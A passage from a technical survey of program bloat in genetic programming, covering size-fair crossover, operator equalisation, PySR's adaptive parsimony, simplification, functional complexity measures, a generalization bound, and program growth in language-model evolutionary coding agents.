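On the first problem, average depth grew by 1.2 levels per generation with ordinary crossover and by 0.2 with size-fair crossover. Average solution size fell from 218 nodes to 63. That is a large reduction for a change that needs no coefficient and only a count of subtree sizes. But size-fair crossover only slows bloat, since programs still grew to 8 to 13 times their initial size.

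Langdon concluded that size-fair crossover made the search no less efficient. The results mostly support him, but on the 11-multiplexer they depended on the starting population. When the first trees were larger than usual, size-fair crossover solved the problem in 43 of 50 runs, compared with only 10 for ordinary crossover. Ordinary crossover did better when the first trees had random shapes, with 36 solved runs to 18. Langdon counts only the first difference as statistically reliable, although a gap of 18 runs out of 50 would rarely arise by chance.

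He also tested a homologous version, which chooses the subtree of the right size whose position is closest to the removed subtree's, hoping code would work better in a place similar to its original one. Programs usually ended slightly smaller than with size-fair crossover, but the search was hardly any better. On the first problem, 16% of the children were identical to their first parent, compared with 7% for size-fair crossover.

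Langdon suggests that size-fair crossover suppresses removal bias and that the remaining growth has another cause, probably inviable code. The upper limit on the replacement's size may also help slow growth. Luke's depth theory would also explain the remaining growth. Size-fair crossover doesn't restrict depth, and runs that began with larger or randomly shaped trees moved towards deeper trees than ordinary crossover produced at the same size.

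### A fixed number of places for each size

Operator equalisation controls which program sizes can enter the population, without changing crossover. Researchers developed it alongside the crossover bias theory, the idea that crossover causes bloat by repeatedly producing tiny, unfit programs.

In the original version, the user chooses a maximum size and a target distribution, such as an equal number of programs at every size. Dignum and Poli, in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, took the idea partly from a technique that corrects badly exposed photographs by adjusting how many pixels have each brightness. Each group of sizes has an acceptance probability. The system makes a child, looks up the probability for its size, and either accepts it or tries again. After each generation, it updates every probability:

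new probability = old probability + 0.1 · (target − actual) / target

If the target for a group is 200 programs, its acceptance probability falls by 0.05 when the group has 300 and rises by 0.025 when it has 150. The system can reject a child without running it, so rejection takes little computation.

With 10,000 programs and a maximum of 100 nodes, the population matched an even target distribution of program sizes within about 20 generations, and average size then stayed constant. On 10-bit parity, targets that favoured long programs gave better final fitness than a plain cap of 100 nodes, and a target that favoured short ones gave the worst. On a regression problem with ten variables, every target did worse than the plain cap.

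To find out why, Dignum and Poli generated random programs in 20 groups of different sizes. On the parity problem, the smallest programs never got more than half of the 1,024 cases right, and the best score rose with size. On the regression problem, the smallest programs had the best scores, although an exact solution needs at least 19 nodes. A regression search benefits from short programs at first and longer ones later, so no fixed target suits the whole run.

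### Letting the target follow fitness

Sara Silva and Stephen Dignum therefore made the target adjust itself in 2009. Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, explains the procedure in detail:

1. Divide the possible sizes into bins of equal width. With a width of 5, bin 1 holds programs of 1 to 5 nodes, bin 2 holds those of 6 to 10, and so on.
2. Calculate the average fitness in each bin and share out the places in the population in proportion. If the averages in three bins are 2, 5 and 3, a population of 100 has 20, 50 and 30 places.
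3. Make a child and find its bin. If the bin has room, accept the child.
4. If the bin is full, run the child and accept it only if it is fitter than every program in the bin, which then gains a place.
5. If the child is too large for any existing bin, run it and accept it only if it is the best program found so far. The system then opens a bin for it, along with any missing bins in between, each with one place.

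The system recalculates the target in every generation. Suppose the last bin is bin 3, which ends at 15 nodes, and a new child has 23 nodes, which would put it in bin 5. If the child has the best fitness found so far, the system opens bin 5 with the child in it and bin 4 with room for one program. Otherwise it discards the child. The rule of accepting an oversized child only if it sets a fitness record comes from Silva and Almeida's dynamic depth limit.

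Suppose 80 programs are in one size bin and 20 in another, with the same average fitness. Selection in proportion to fitness would take about 80% of the parents from the first bin. With this target, equalisation gives each bin 50 places, however many programs it had before, so a size that became common earlier in the run has no lasting advantage.

Another self-adjusting implementation, which Silva developed with Leonardo Vanneschi, mutates an unwanted child instead of discarding it. Small mutations add or remove a few nodes until the child fits a nearby bin with room. This saves the work of making and testing a replacement, and the new version was more efficient and more predictable on a difficult regression problem. However, the mutations may also damage the program.

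### "Essentially bloat free"

The review *Bloat* claims that GP with operator equalisation is "essentially bloat free" and that the true reasons for bloat are finally understood. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, since average program size levelled off with equalisation on several real problems, including predicting drug toxicity and detecting burned land in satellite images.

The evidence for the second claim is much weaker, partly because of what Silva found when she tried to rebuild the method from older techniques. She used brood recombination, which makes several children from each pair of parents and keeps the best, to remove tiny unfit programs, and the dynamic depth limit to keep out needlessly large ones. If equalisation worked by removing both groups, this combination should have behaved similarly.

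She tested this on a data set of 260 drug compounds, each described by 241 molecular measurements. The programs had to predict how much of an oral dose reaches the bloodstream. Brood recombination kept small programs out of the population, but none of the combinations controlled size nearly as well as equalisation.

The difference was in the target, which was almost flat, with roughly the same number of places for every size, including the very small sizes that are harmful according to the crossover bias theory. Silva traced this to a few extremely bad programs that appeared in practically every generation. For example, suppose three bins have average errors of 30, 35 and 40, and the system turns errors into fitness by subtracting them from the worst error in the population. The table shows how the system divides 300 places, first without and then with a fourth bin that contains one program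 with an error of 10,000.

| Average error in the bin | Places without the bad program | Places with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 100 |
| 35 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 0 | 100 |
| 10,000 | – | 0 |

Next to an error of 10,000, the other three bins look equally good.

Silva then gave all the bins the same capacity on purpose. Programs ended at about the same average size as with normal equalisation, and their fitness on the training data was significantly better than with any other method she tried. On unseen data, the methods didn't differ significantly. She cautions that this flat version also rejects more children and so searches more, which may explain the better training results.

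These results make crossover bias a less convincing explanation of the method's success. Equalisation worked while keeping many small programs, apparently because it never stopped searching among them. Its success also fits the size-change equation. Under a flat target, larger programs can have more children than small ones, but the children must compete for a fixed number of places at each size. Equalisation therefore counters every cause of bloat that depends on large programs leaving more descendants. Silva left open whether the earlier successes also came from an accidentally flat target.

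Programs can still grow, because any new best program can extend the range of sizes. On a multiplexer problem, this growth has to stop once a program is perfect. On regression, a long series of tiny improvements, like those in Langdon and Banzhaf's runs, could keep raising the maximum size. Equalisation also doesn't remove idle code within a program.

The computing time is hard to judge. The self-adjusting version that rejects children has to evaluate any child whose bin is full or missing, and it discards most of these if they are no improvement. If it discards three evaluated children for every one it accepts, 50 generations take as many evaluations as 200 ordinary ones. Smaller programs could make up for this. If programs averaged 60 nodes instead of 300, the run would still execute fewer nodes in total.

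Silva describes equalisation as inefficient and compares results by generation and program size, without counting evaluations. The published comparison doesn't show that equalisation beats ordinary GP with the same amount of computation. A fair test would give both the same number of node executions. Silva argues that in practice the quality of the final program usually matters more than the time taken to find it, which is reasonable for someone who needs one short formula and can wait for it.

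### Adaptive parsimony in PySR

PySR, a free symbolic regression tool by the physicist Miles Cranmer, combines a flat target with a penalty. Its adaptive parsimony penalises whichever sizes are over-represented, unlike a fixed penalty, which always falls hardest on the largest programs. Cranmer's 2023 paper on the tool gives the formula

adjusted error = error · exp(frecency of the program's size)

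where "frecency" combines how frequently and how recently programs of that size have appeared. PySR measures it by counting sizes in a moving window. If 9-node formulas become common, their adjusted errors rise and they win fewer tournaments, until other sizes catch up. The same happens to 3-node formulas if they take over, so the rule also works against the collapse to tiny programs that strong size penalties can cause.

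In version 1 of PySR, the exponent is the share of recent programs with that size, multiplied by a constant the user can change. The default constant was 20 in earlier versions and is now 1,040, which makes the rule much stricter. Suppose 4% of recent programs are the same size as one formula, and 3% are the same size as another.

| Constant | How many times smaller the first formula's error must be to match the second |
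|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 1,040 | about 33,000 |

With the newer default, the rarity of a formula's size can easily outweigh its accuracy when formulas of different sizes compete. Formulas of the same size get the same penalty, so only accuracy matters between them. This suits PySR, which gives the user the best formula it has found at each size.

PySR applies the same idea when it decides whether to keep a mutated formula. By default, if a mutation moves a formula from a size with a 2% share to one with a 4% share, PySR accepts it at most half the time. This limit doesn't apply to a mutation in the opposite direction.

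The fixed penalty per node is zero by default, so adaptive parsimony doesn't favour short formulas as such. A separate cap limits formulas to 30 nodes by default, so PySR's short formulas can't be attributed to adaptive parsimony alone. If every size from 1 to 30 were equally common, the average would be 15.5 nodes. Like equalisation, adaptive parsimony counteracts the reproductive advantage of large programs whatever its source, but it leaves redundant code in place.

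### Ways to simplify a program

Simplification deletes that code directly. The most familiar method is algebraic rewriting, which Koza included in his 1992 book as an editing operation. The system replaces patterns such as 0 · X with shorter expressions. It can reduce P + 0 · (x · x) to P with two rules, one that turns 0 · X into 0 and one that turns P + 0 into P.

Rewriting only simplifies patterns it has a rule for, and some ordinary rules are wrong for GP's modified functions. If division by zero returns 1, replacing x/x with 1 is safe for every x, but replacing (x · y)/y with x is not, because the original returns 1 when y is 0.

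Equivalent decision simplification needs no list of patterns. It compares every subtree with a set of simple expressions supplied by the user, often just the variables and constants. It replaces any larger subtree that is equivalent to one of these expressions, and repeats this until it finds no more. But according to *DORE* (2022), a work on bloat control in symbolic regression, simplifying one generation of large programs can take as long as evaluating several generations, which is not uncommon even on simple problems.

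A system can also delete a piece of code, rerun the program and keep the deletion if the results on all the fitness cases stay the same. This catches inviable code, self-cancelling code such as X − X, and the large constant subtrees that made up most of Langdon's multiplexer programs. But checking each node of a 1,000-node program would take about 1,000 evaluations, so a system is unlikely to do this for every program in every generation.

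This test also depends on the fitness cases. If x never exceeds 1 in the data, the system will delete a branch that runs only when x is above 5, even if a user later needs it. That isn't always a loss, because evolution never tested the branch. In 2017, Thomas Helmuth and colleagues simplified evolved programs by trying deletions in this way, and the shorter programs often worked better on unseen cases.

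### During the run or at the end

Simplifying only the final program is safe because it can't disturb the search. Simplifying during the run saves evaluation time, but it doesn't remove the pressure to grow. In the experiments by Soule, Foster and Dickinson, and in Luke's, other redundant code replaced the kind they had suppressed. Simplification limits the buildup of idle code it can recognise, along with the protection and hitchhiking that such code makes possible. It doesn't remove crossover bias or the advantage of deep changes.

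Thomas Haynes warned in 1998 that removing redundant code can make a population converge prematurely. For example, the two longer versions of P from the first section, P + 0 · (x · x) and P + (x − x), are different programs, and crossover can take different pieces from each. Simplification reduces both to P. If this happens throughout a population, crossover mostly exchanges pieces of the same program and has little new material to combine.

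Some indirect evidence supports him. On +2-MAJORITY, tie-breaking by size fails because it rejects the first copy of a missing variable, and a simplifier would delete that copy too. So code with no present use can be a necessary step toward a solution. The evidence is indirect because it concerns a single tree rather than the variety in a population.

Experiments with simplification during the run are more encouraging. Dale Hooper and Nicholas Flann reported better accuracy with it in 1996. In 2009, David Kinzett, Mark Johnston and Mengjie Zhang found that it reduced program size, memory use and computing time. They compared algebraic rewriting with numerical simplification, which prunes code that has little numerical effect. Both methods destroyed some of the small subtrees that programs shared, but compensated by generating new and more varied ones. Silva and Costa's basic depth limit also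 did well on regression despite low variety. Haynes's warning is therefore a good reason to monitor variety, but not to avoid simplification altogether.

The frequency of simplification probably matters as well. PySR evolves its formulas for many steps, then simplifies them and adjusts their constants, and then repeats the cycle. Cranmer chose not to simplify after every change because a redundant formula can be a useful intermediate step. For example, a simplifier would reduce x · x − x · x to the constant 0, but if the expression is kept, changing one leaf turns it into x · x − x · y.

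## Complexity that a size count does not measure

The caps, penalties and size targets in the previous sections all count nodes or levels. These counts give little information about functional complexity, which is how intricate a program's input-output behaviour is. This matters most in symbolic regression. Short formulas can overfit badly, meaning that they fit their training data much better than new data, although people often hope that a short formula will hold on both.

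### A four-node wave and a thirteen-node line

The formula sin(1/x) has four nodes, but it changes direction 16 times between x = 0.02 and x = 1, and infinitely many more times between zero and 0.02. The formula ((x + x) + 0 · (x · x)) + (x − x) has 13 nodes and simplifies to the straight line 2x. If the two formulas had the same error, a size penalty or a tie-break by size would favour sin(1/x).

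This happens partly because sine counts as one node, just as addition does. A formula that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication needs at least 17 copies of x to change direction 16 times, so it has at least 33 nodes.

Capping the node count also does not limit how steep a formula can be. The formula exp(exp(x)) has three nodes, and its value rises from about 1,618 at x = 2 to about 3,520 at x = 2.1.

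A node count also doesn't measure the complexity of constants, because a constant counts as one node however many digits it has. For example, if c is 1011π, or about 3,176, then sin(c · x) is negative at x = 0.1, positive at 0.01 and negative at 0.001. With more digits in c, the same four nodes can reproduce any list of signs at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, even a random one. A penalty based on description length instead of node count can take these digits into account.

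### Counting only the active code

Active size is the number of nodes left after removing introns. The 13-node formula reduces to x + x, which has three nodes, while sin(1/x) still has four. Active size therefore correctly ranks the first formula as simpler, but by only one node. Because it still counts nodes, it gives the sum of ten copies of x a size of 19, even though that sum, like x + x, is a straight line.

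Nordin and Banzhaf (1995), in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, argued that GP has a built-in pressure towards short and general solutions, visible when one measures size without introns. Their reasoning follows from the protection theory, under which selection favours both shorter active code and more introns, so the total may grow while the active part shrinks. In a program with 10 active nodes and 10 inviable ones, shrinking the active part to 5 nodes raises the chance that crossover misses it from 50% to 67%. Shortening helps less as introns build up. With 90 inviable nodes, the same change raises the chance only from 90% to 95%.

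A later experiment fits the link between many introns and short active code, but not the idea that short active code generalizes better. In 1996 Banzhaf, Frank Francone and Nordin raised the mutation rate in GP well above its usual level. The programs then had fewer introns and longer active code, and they did better on new data, according to Magessi's *Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (2024). The higher mutation rate also kept the population more varied, which may be the real reason for the improvement.

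### Measuring the output instead

In 2009, Ekaterina Vladislavleva and colleagues proposed measuring a program's complexity by its order of nonlinearity, the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates the program's output to a chosen accuracy. Dabhi and Chaudhary explain that overfitted formulas tend to oscillate, so approximating them requires a high-degree polynomial.

The line 2x has order 1. The order of sin(1/x) depends on the range of x. If the approximation has to stay within 0.05 of the curve, a parabola is good enough between 0.5 and 1. Between 0.1 and 1 the curve turns three times, and a polynomial that follows it this closely has to turn at least as often, so its degree is at least 4. Between 0.02 and 1 the degree is at least 17.

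During a run, Vladislavleva's group alternated between minimizing error together with size and minimizing error together with nonlinearity. The resulting formulas were both compact and smooth. Magessi notes that the nonlinearity measure can overestimate complexity and is hard to extend to several inputs.

Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, proposed a measure that needs only the program's outputs on the fitness cases. It's a rough stand-in for curvature, and works as follows for a single input:

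1. Sort the fitness cases by x and join the program's outputs with straight segments.
2. Calculate the slope of each segment.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the slopes of neighbouring segments.

With ten cases at x = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the slopes for sin(1/x) are about −4.1, 7.7, 7.9, 3.1, 0.9, −0.1, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.5. The first change, from −4.1 to 7.7, contributes more than half of the total.

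| Measure | 2x written with 13 nodes | sin(1/x) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13 | 4 |
| Active size | 3 | 4 |
| Order of nonlinearity, x from 0.1 to 1 | 1 | At least 4 |
| Slope-based complexity, ten cases | 0 | 20.5 |

The slope-based measure also has gaps. Its total for sin(1/x) falls to 1.4 if the cases start at 0.5 instead of 0.1, and it ignores what the curve does between neighbouring cases. It measures bends but not steepness, so the line 1000x scores zero.

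With several inputs, we sort the cases by each input in turn and add the results. A formula that uses many inputs can therefore get a high score even if its surface is flat. Take x + y at the three points (1, 1), (2, 5) and (3, 2). Sorted by x, the outputs are 2, 7 and 5, the slopes are 5 and −2, and the score is 7, only because y rises and then falls.

Other measures avoid some of these problems. In *A Quantitative Study of Learning and Generalization in Genetic Programming* (2011), Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues measured complexity as the share of training points at which the function is rugged, judged by how much the outputs of nearby points differ. *Data-Informed Model Complexity Metric for Optimizing Symbolic Regression Models* (2025) estimates how many independent directions the data really vary in, so that the search can favour formulas of matching complexity.

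### Overfitting without bloat

Comparing bloat with overfitting requires a measure of each. Vanneschi and colleagues measure bloat as the relative growth in average program length since the first generation, divided by the relative improvement in average fitness. If average length grows from 20 to 60 nodes while average error falls from 50 to 40, bloat is 200% divided by 20%, or 10.

Their overfitting measure is zero whenever the best program does better on the test data than on the training data, or sets a new record on the test data. Otherwise it is the current gap between training and test error minus the gap at the last record. Suppose training error was 10 and test error was 12 at the last record. If training error later falls to 6 and test error rises to 15, overfitting is 9 − 2 = 7. Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that the result depends on how one splits the data.

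The clearest cases of overfitting without bloat come from operator equalisation, which keeps average program size nearly constant. Vanneschi and Silva (2009), in *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming*, used it to predict drug toxicity, and Silva and Vanneschi (2012) used it to predict the share of an oral dose that reaches the bloodstream. According to Magessi, such runs overfitted without bloating.

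Even a very small program can easily overfit drug data. One data set in Magessi's experiments has 131 drugs and 626 molecular measurements for each. If none of the measurements were related to the target, about six would still pass a significance test at the 1% level. A program with a single leaf could pick one of these and look useful on the training data.

Magessi also reviews experiments in which size control did little for accuracy on new data. In 2006, Christian Gagné and colleagues used lexicographic parsimony pressure on six classification data sets. The best programs became much smaller, but their accuracy on the test data stayed about the same. A 2005 study of the Tarpeian method on symbolic regression found better accuracy on new data for some problems and worse for others, particularly at high rejection rates. Size control is therefore useful for getting shorter formulas, but it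 doesn't reliably prevent overfitting.

### Bloat without overfitting

Langdon's multiplexer runs are an extreme example of the opposite case. The trees were huge, and most of their code had no effect on the output. But the fitness test covered every possible input, so there were no unseen inputs on which a perfect program could fail.

Magessi's experiments are more relevant to real data, because she selected against functional complexity but not against size. She used eight regression data sets on subjects such as crime, air pollution, concrete, stock prices and drugs. For each data set she made 30 runs with different random splits, using 70% of the data for training. Each population had 100 programs and evolved for 500 generations under Koza's depth cap of 17.

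The ordinary runs selected parents by error alone. The main alternative was a double tournament, in which programs first competed on error in groups of four, and the winner with the lower slope-based complexity then became the parent. Another version compared programs on error and complexity in a single step.

Both versions significantly changed the gap between training and test error on all of the eight data sets except Boston house prices. Test error also fell on most data sets. On concrete, where ordinary GP hardly overfitted, both versions made training and test error slightly worse.

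The double tournament reduced overfitting on the pollution, crime and drug toxicity problems without making the best programs smaller than those from ordinary runs. This supports the claim by Vanneschi and colleagues that removing overfitting does not necessarily remove bloat. It does not prove that these programs were bloated, because Magessi compared their sizes with those from ordinary runs and did not count their introns.

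It's also unclear whether smoothness helped. Her version of the measure sums over only the inputs a formula uses, so dropping an input always lowers the score. In one run on the crime data, the best formula used 7 inputs with the double tournament and 12 without it. A formula with fewer inputs has fewer chances to fit a coincidence, so the method may have worked largely by selecting inputs. Penalising only the number of inputs could separate the two effects.

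Strong selection for simplicity also reduced accuracy. When selection compared programs on complexity first and error second, the resulting formulas were too simple to fit any of the eight data sets well.

### How well functional complexity predicts overfitting

Magessi reports rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.92 between slope-based complexity and the gap between the two errors, where 1 would mean that both rank the programs in the same order. These figures probably overstate how well the measure tracks overfitting, because they pool the best programs from every generation and from both kinds of run. In ordinary runs, complexity and overfitting usually both rise over time, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

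Earlier results were much less favourable. In *An Empirical Study of Functional Complexity as an Indicator of Overfitting* (2011), Trujillo, Silva and colleagues tested the slope-based measure and another based on how irregular a function is at each point. Both appeared to be poor indicators of overfitting. Magessi's experiment is still useful in practice, because selecting against high scores reduced overfitting, whatever the correlation means. But a user probably shouldn't take a low score as a sign that a particular formula will fit new data well.

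### A bound with two costs

Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, approached the question with a proof. They derived a limit on how much worse a formula can do on new data than on its training data. It has one term for the choice of a tree structure and another for the fitting of its constants. With high probability, for every formula within the caps:

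expected error ≤ training error + C₁ · R · G · √(s/m) + C₂ · B · √(log N / m) + a small term for the confidence level

Error here is on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the number of training cases, and C₁ and C₂ are fixed numbers. The other symbols are:

- **s**: the size cap, in nodes.
- **N**: the number of different tree structures within the size and depth caps.
- **B**: the largest value that a prediction can have.
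- **R**: a limit on how large the constants can be, taken together.
- **G**: the sensitivity, which is the most that a prediction can change when the constants change by one unit.

The term with N is the cost of choosing a structure. If a search can choose among a huge number of structures, one of them is likely to fit the training data by luck. When every function takes one or two arguments, log N grows roughly in proportion to s. Each node adds about

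log(4cos²(π/(D + 2)) · number of functions · (number of fixed terminals + 1))

where D is the depth cap and the extra 1 stands for an adjustable constant. With six functions, one variable and a depth cap of 17, this is 3.84 per node.

Halving the size cap lowers this term by about 29%. Lowering the depth cap from 17 to 5 while keeping the same size cap lowers it by only 2.4%. The number of inputs matters more. With four functions and 626 inputs, each node counts for 1.9 times as much as with seven inputs, which is another reason to expect small programs to overfit the drug data.

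The term with R and G accounts for fitting the constants. It also contains s, because a formula can't have more constants than nodes, so halving the size cap lowers that factor by 29% too. But the cap does little to R and G, which can raise the term by far more than the cap lowers it. Nomura and colleagues compare exp(exp(c · x)), which has five nodes, with sin(c₁ · x) + c₂ · x, which has eight. If x goes up to 1 and c up to 2, a small change in c can change the first formula's output by almost 12,000 times as much. For the second formula, the factor is never more than about 1.4.

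G is the worst case over all formulas the caps allow, so in this example it is at least 12,000 once exponentials are available and the size cap is at least five nodes. Lowering G would require a size cap too small for most problems. For sin(c · x) with c = 1011π, the sensitivity is at most 1, but R must be at least 3,176 to allow that constant.

Other methods act on these quantities more directly. Interval arithmetic computes the range of values each node can produce and rejects formulas whose output could become infinite or undefined. This limits B and tends to remove sensitive formulas. Replacing division with a smoother function also lowers G.

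Nomura and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case that may be conservative in practice. For example, with a cap of 50 nodes and the 3.84 per node above, log N is about 190. With 100 training cases and both C₂ and B equal to 1, the structure term alone is about 1.4, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 19,000 cases. The bound is therefore useful for comparing design choices, but not for predicting the error of a particular formula.

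Formulas that differ only in their introns also count as separate structures. For example, P and P + 0 · (x · x) count as two, although they make the same predictions. Nomura and colleagues interpret bloat as an expansion of the set of formulas under consideration, which could increase overfitting. Under a fixed cap, though, that set is the same in every generation, so the bound doesn't get worse when the population's formulas grow close to the cap.

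### Whether a cap moves complexity elsewhere

A size cap doesn't measure functional complexity, and it might also increase it. If selection rewards lower error and the cap rules out longer formulas, the remaining way to improve is to fit the data more closely with the same number of nodes, using functions such as sine and finely tuned constants. This is plausible, but there is no good experimental evidence for it.

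A direct test would compare the functional complexity of formulas evolved with and without a size cap, at the same training error. Matching the error is important because a cap may also stop a run from fitting the data well, which would lower complexity for a different reason. None of the experiments above included this comparison.

The best-supported case of displacement is one kind of redundant code replacing another. Because this code had no effect on the output, the case provides little evidence about how intricate the output becomes.

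The flat version of operator equalisation that Silva tested had an advantage on the training data but not on new data, so its formulas probably overfitted more. Its extra searching could explain this even if the size limits had no effect.

*Evaluation Time Control* reports that limiting programs' running time instead of their size gave more accurate models in 17 of 20 problem scenarios. Functions that each count as one node can take different amounts of time to run, so this suggests that a size count leaves out something useful. The result doesn't show that controlling size made the programs more complex.

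In Magessi's ordinary runs, slope-based complexity kept rising on most of the data sets under a depth cap of 17. All her runs had the same cap, so complexity might have risen just as much without one. Her programs also used only the four arithmetic operations and no constants, so they could not become more complex through other functions or through constants, two of the most likely ways. Her runs that selected against functional complexity partly test the reverse effect, whether limiting complexity makes programs larger. The best programs in those runs reached about the same size as in ordinary runs, so there was no sign of this effect.

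## Program growth when language models write the variations

Traditional GP changes code at random and relies on selection to keep the useful results. Some newer systems keep the selection but have a large language model write the changes. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, call such a system an evolutionary coding agent. It has a task with an automatic evaluator, a stored population of programs, one or more language models, and a procedure that chooses which programs the models see next. A typical step works as follows:

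1. The system picks one or more stored programs, usually favouring high scores.
2. It puts their code into a prompt, often with scores or error messages, and asks the model for a new version.
3. The model returns a complete program or a list of edits.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program if it works. Some systems also require it to score better than its parent.

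In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch, an early example, to look for large sets of vectors in which no three lie on a line. FunSearch shows the model two programs from the same part of the population, labelled as versions 0 and 1 in order of score, and the model writes version 2. The model changes only the function that chooses the next vector to add. After about a million samples per experiment, FunSearch had found a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before.

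### Which causes of bloat could carry over

The score usually doesn't depend on program length, so neutral changes that add idle code are still possible. But several explanations of bloat depend on random subtree crossover, which the language model replaces. The last column of the table is inferred from GP, not from experiments with language models.

| Cause of growth in GP | What it requires | With a language model |
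|---|---|---|
| Removal bias and crossover bias | Random exchanges of subtrees | Should disappear |
| Protection from damage | Changes that usually do harm, but less often in longer programs | Could remain, though a model can choose where to edit |
| Hitchhiking | Idle code that spreads with useful code | Should remain, because one edit can add many lines |
| Drift towards longer programs | A search that moves freely among equally fit programs | Could remain if the model keeps producing new structures |

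There is also a possible new cause. Subtree crossover conserves average program size, but a language model has no such constraint, so the size-change equation needs its second term:

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness + average size difference between child and parent

The average in the second term counts each parent once for every child it has. If a model's versions are one line longer than their parents on average, a chain of 50 edits adds about 50 lines even if selection ignores length. A model that tends to tidy code would shorten programs instead.

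In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied how a language model mutates programs without selection. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite take a small program that steers an agent around a grid and mutate it 300 times in a row, and they accepted every valid result. They ran 150 of these chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. To compare structures, they kept only each program's shape and ignored which actions, directions and tests it used.

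The median chain of variations written by the language model visited about 10 program structures, compared with about 143 for random subtree mutation with tree depth capped at four. Programs with the same structure have the same number of nodes, so a chain with 10 structures can have at most 10 different sizes. A model that keeps returning to the same few structures can't drift steadily towards longer programs.

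The number of structures visited depends heavily on the prompt and the model. Asking for "exploratory modifications" gave an average of 140 structures, while asking for "a small mutation" gave 1.7. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225, so drift may still be possible with some models. Gurkan and colleagues measured the variety of programs rather than their sizes, and used one small language, so their results are only indirect evidence about growth.

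### Length in 121 recorded runs

Pelleriti and colleagues measured program length directly. Their data set, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs from four agent frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) and five language models. Each run had 100 iterations. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python, such as circle packing, and ten C++ problems from programming contests.

For each run, they followed the best program found so far and compared it with the starting program.

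| Tasks | Final length, relative to the start (median) | Final number of numeric constants, relative to the start (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Programming contests | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |

A 60-line program for a mathematics task would typically grow to about 80 lines. The contest runs started from much larger programs, which may have left less to add.

The growth on mathematics tasks doesn't count as bloat, because each new best program had to score higher than the previous one. But the measurement can't detect most bloat, because it tracks only the best program. Once a run stops improving, the recorded length stays the same even if all the new programs are getting longer. The median contest run found its best program about halfway through, so the figures don't measure growth in the second half, when bloat in GP is usually worst.

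Some of the growth that came with better scores could also be idle code. If an edit adds ten lines and only two of them help, the other eight are kept along with them. Deleting lines from the final programs and scoring them again would show how common this is. Pelleriti and colleagues provide software that can remove parts of a program and rerun it, so this test should be feasible.

The runs were short by GP standards. On mathematics tasks, the final program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, because most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the final program. Growth by a third over six edits is about 5% per edit. If that rate continued for 50 edits, programs would become about 11 times as long, but the data don't show that it would.

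### Restored lines and tuned constants

Pelleriti and colleagues compared each added line with the lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines restored deleted code, typically five iterations after its deletion. In one run, a model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again.

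The 30% figure probably overstates exact repetition. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes lines with different numbers and changes that affect only comments or spacing. The share rose in 118 of the 121 runs. Part of this rise may be automatic, because deleted lines accumulate during a run, leaving more for a new line to match.

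These repetitions waste computation, but they aren't bloat. A program that loses a line and later gets it back is no longer than before.

Extra constants can add complexity that a size count misses if they are finely tuned. To see how much of the progress on mathematics tasks came from constants, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had an automatic optimiser adjust a few constants in each, with 24 trials per program. They left the rest of the code unchanged. Tuning improved 22 of the 36. For 15 of them, they also compared the tuned score with the agent's best score by the end of the run, and the tuned score matched or beat it in 13 cases.

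In these cases, the code the agent added later was often unnecessary for reaching the final score. This is probably the finding closest to bloat, although scores did improve as the agent added it. The comparison covers only scores, so it's unclear how many lines tuning would have saved.

The contest runs show that programs can overfit without growing, as also happened with operator equalisation in GP. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs from 30 runs on the contest organisers' private tests. In nine runs, the private score ended lower than it started, although the public score rose. Some of the losses were tiny, but two were above 1,600 rating points.

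### Growth in optimisation algorithms

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, looked at all the programs a run generated instead of only the best ones. They studied agents that evolve optimisation algorithms for three tasks: minimising mathematical functions, packing items into bins as they arrive, and finding short routes through a set of cities. They measured size in tokens, which here means the individual words and symbols of the code.

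Token counts consistently rose during runs of the LLaMEA agent, especially with GPT-4o. By default, LLaMEA keeps a single parent and makes one child at a time, so long programs can't spread by having more surviving children than short ones, as they can in a GP population. The two likely remaining reasons for the growth are that the model tends to add code or that longer programs score better.

More complex programs tended to score better on function minimisation and bin packing, but this correlation may only reflect that complexity and score both rise during a run. On the route problem, simpler programs tended to do better.

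The route problem also provides the best hint of bloat in the strict sense. A version of LLaMEA that tunes its algorithms' parameters found a near-optimal solution within its first 20 evaluations and then stopped improving. Van Stein and colleagues report that complexity clearly rose with the number of evaluations on this problem. If it rose in the same runs, programs kept growing after they had stopped improving. But they don't specify whether the growth was in these runs or in those of Evolution of Heuristics, the other agent tested on the problem, and they don't report how much larger the programs became.

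### A longer search that reported shorter code

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend. They used EvoEngineer, an agent running on GPT-4o, to write Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft. The prompts included statistics about past landings, descriptions of failures and hints about the task. They scored the programs only on average reward, so short code had no direct advantage.

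| | About 45 model calls | About 200 model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 66.6 | 143.6 |
| Successful landings | 40% | 70% |
| Length given in the discussion | 80 lines | 59 lines |
| Length given in the results table | 30–50 lines | 59 lines |

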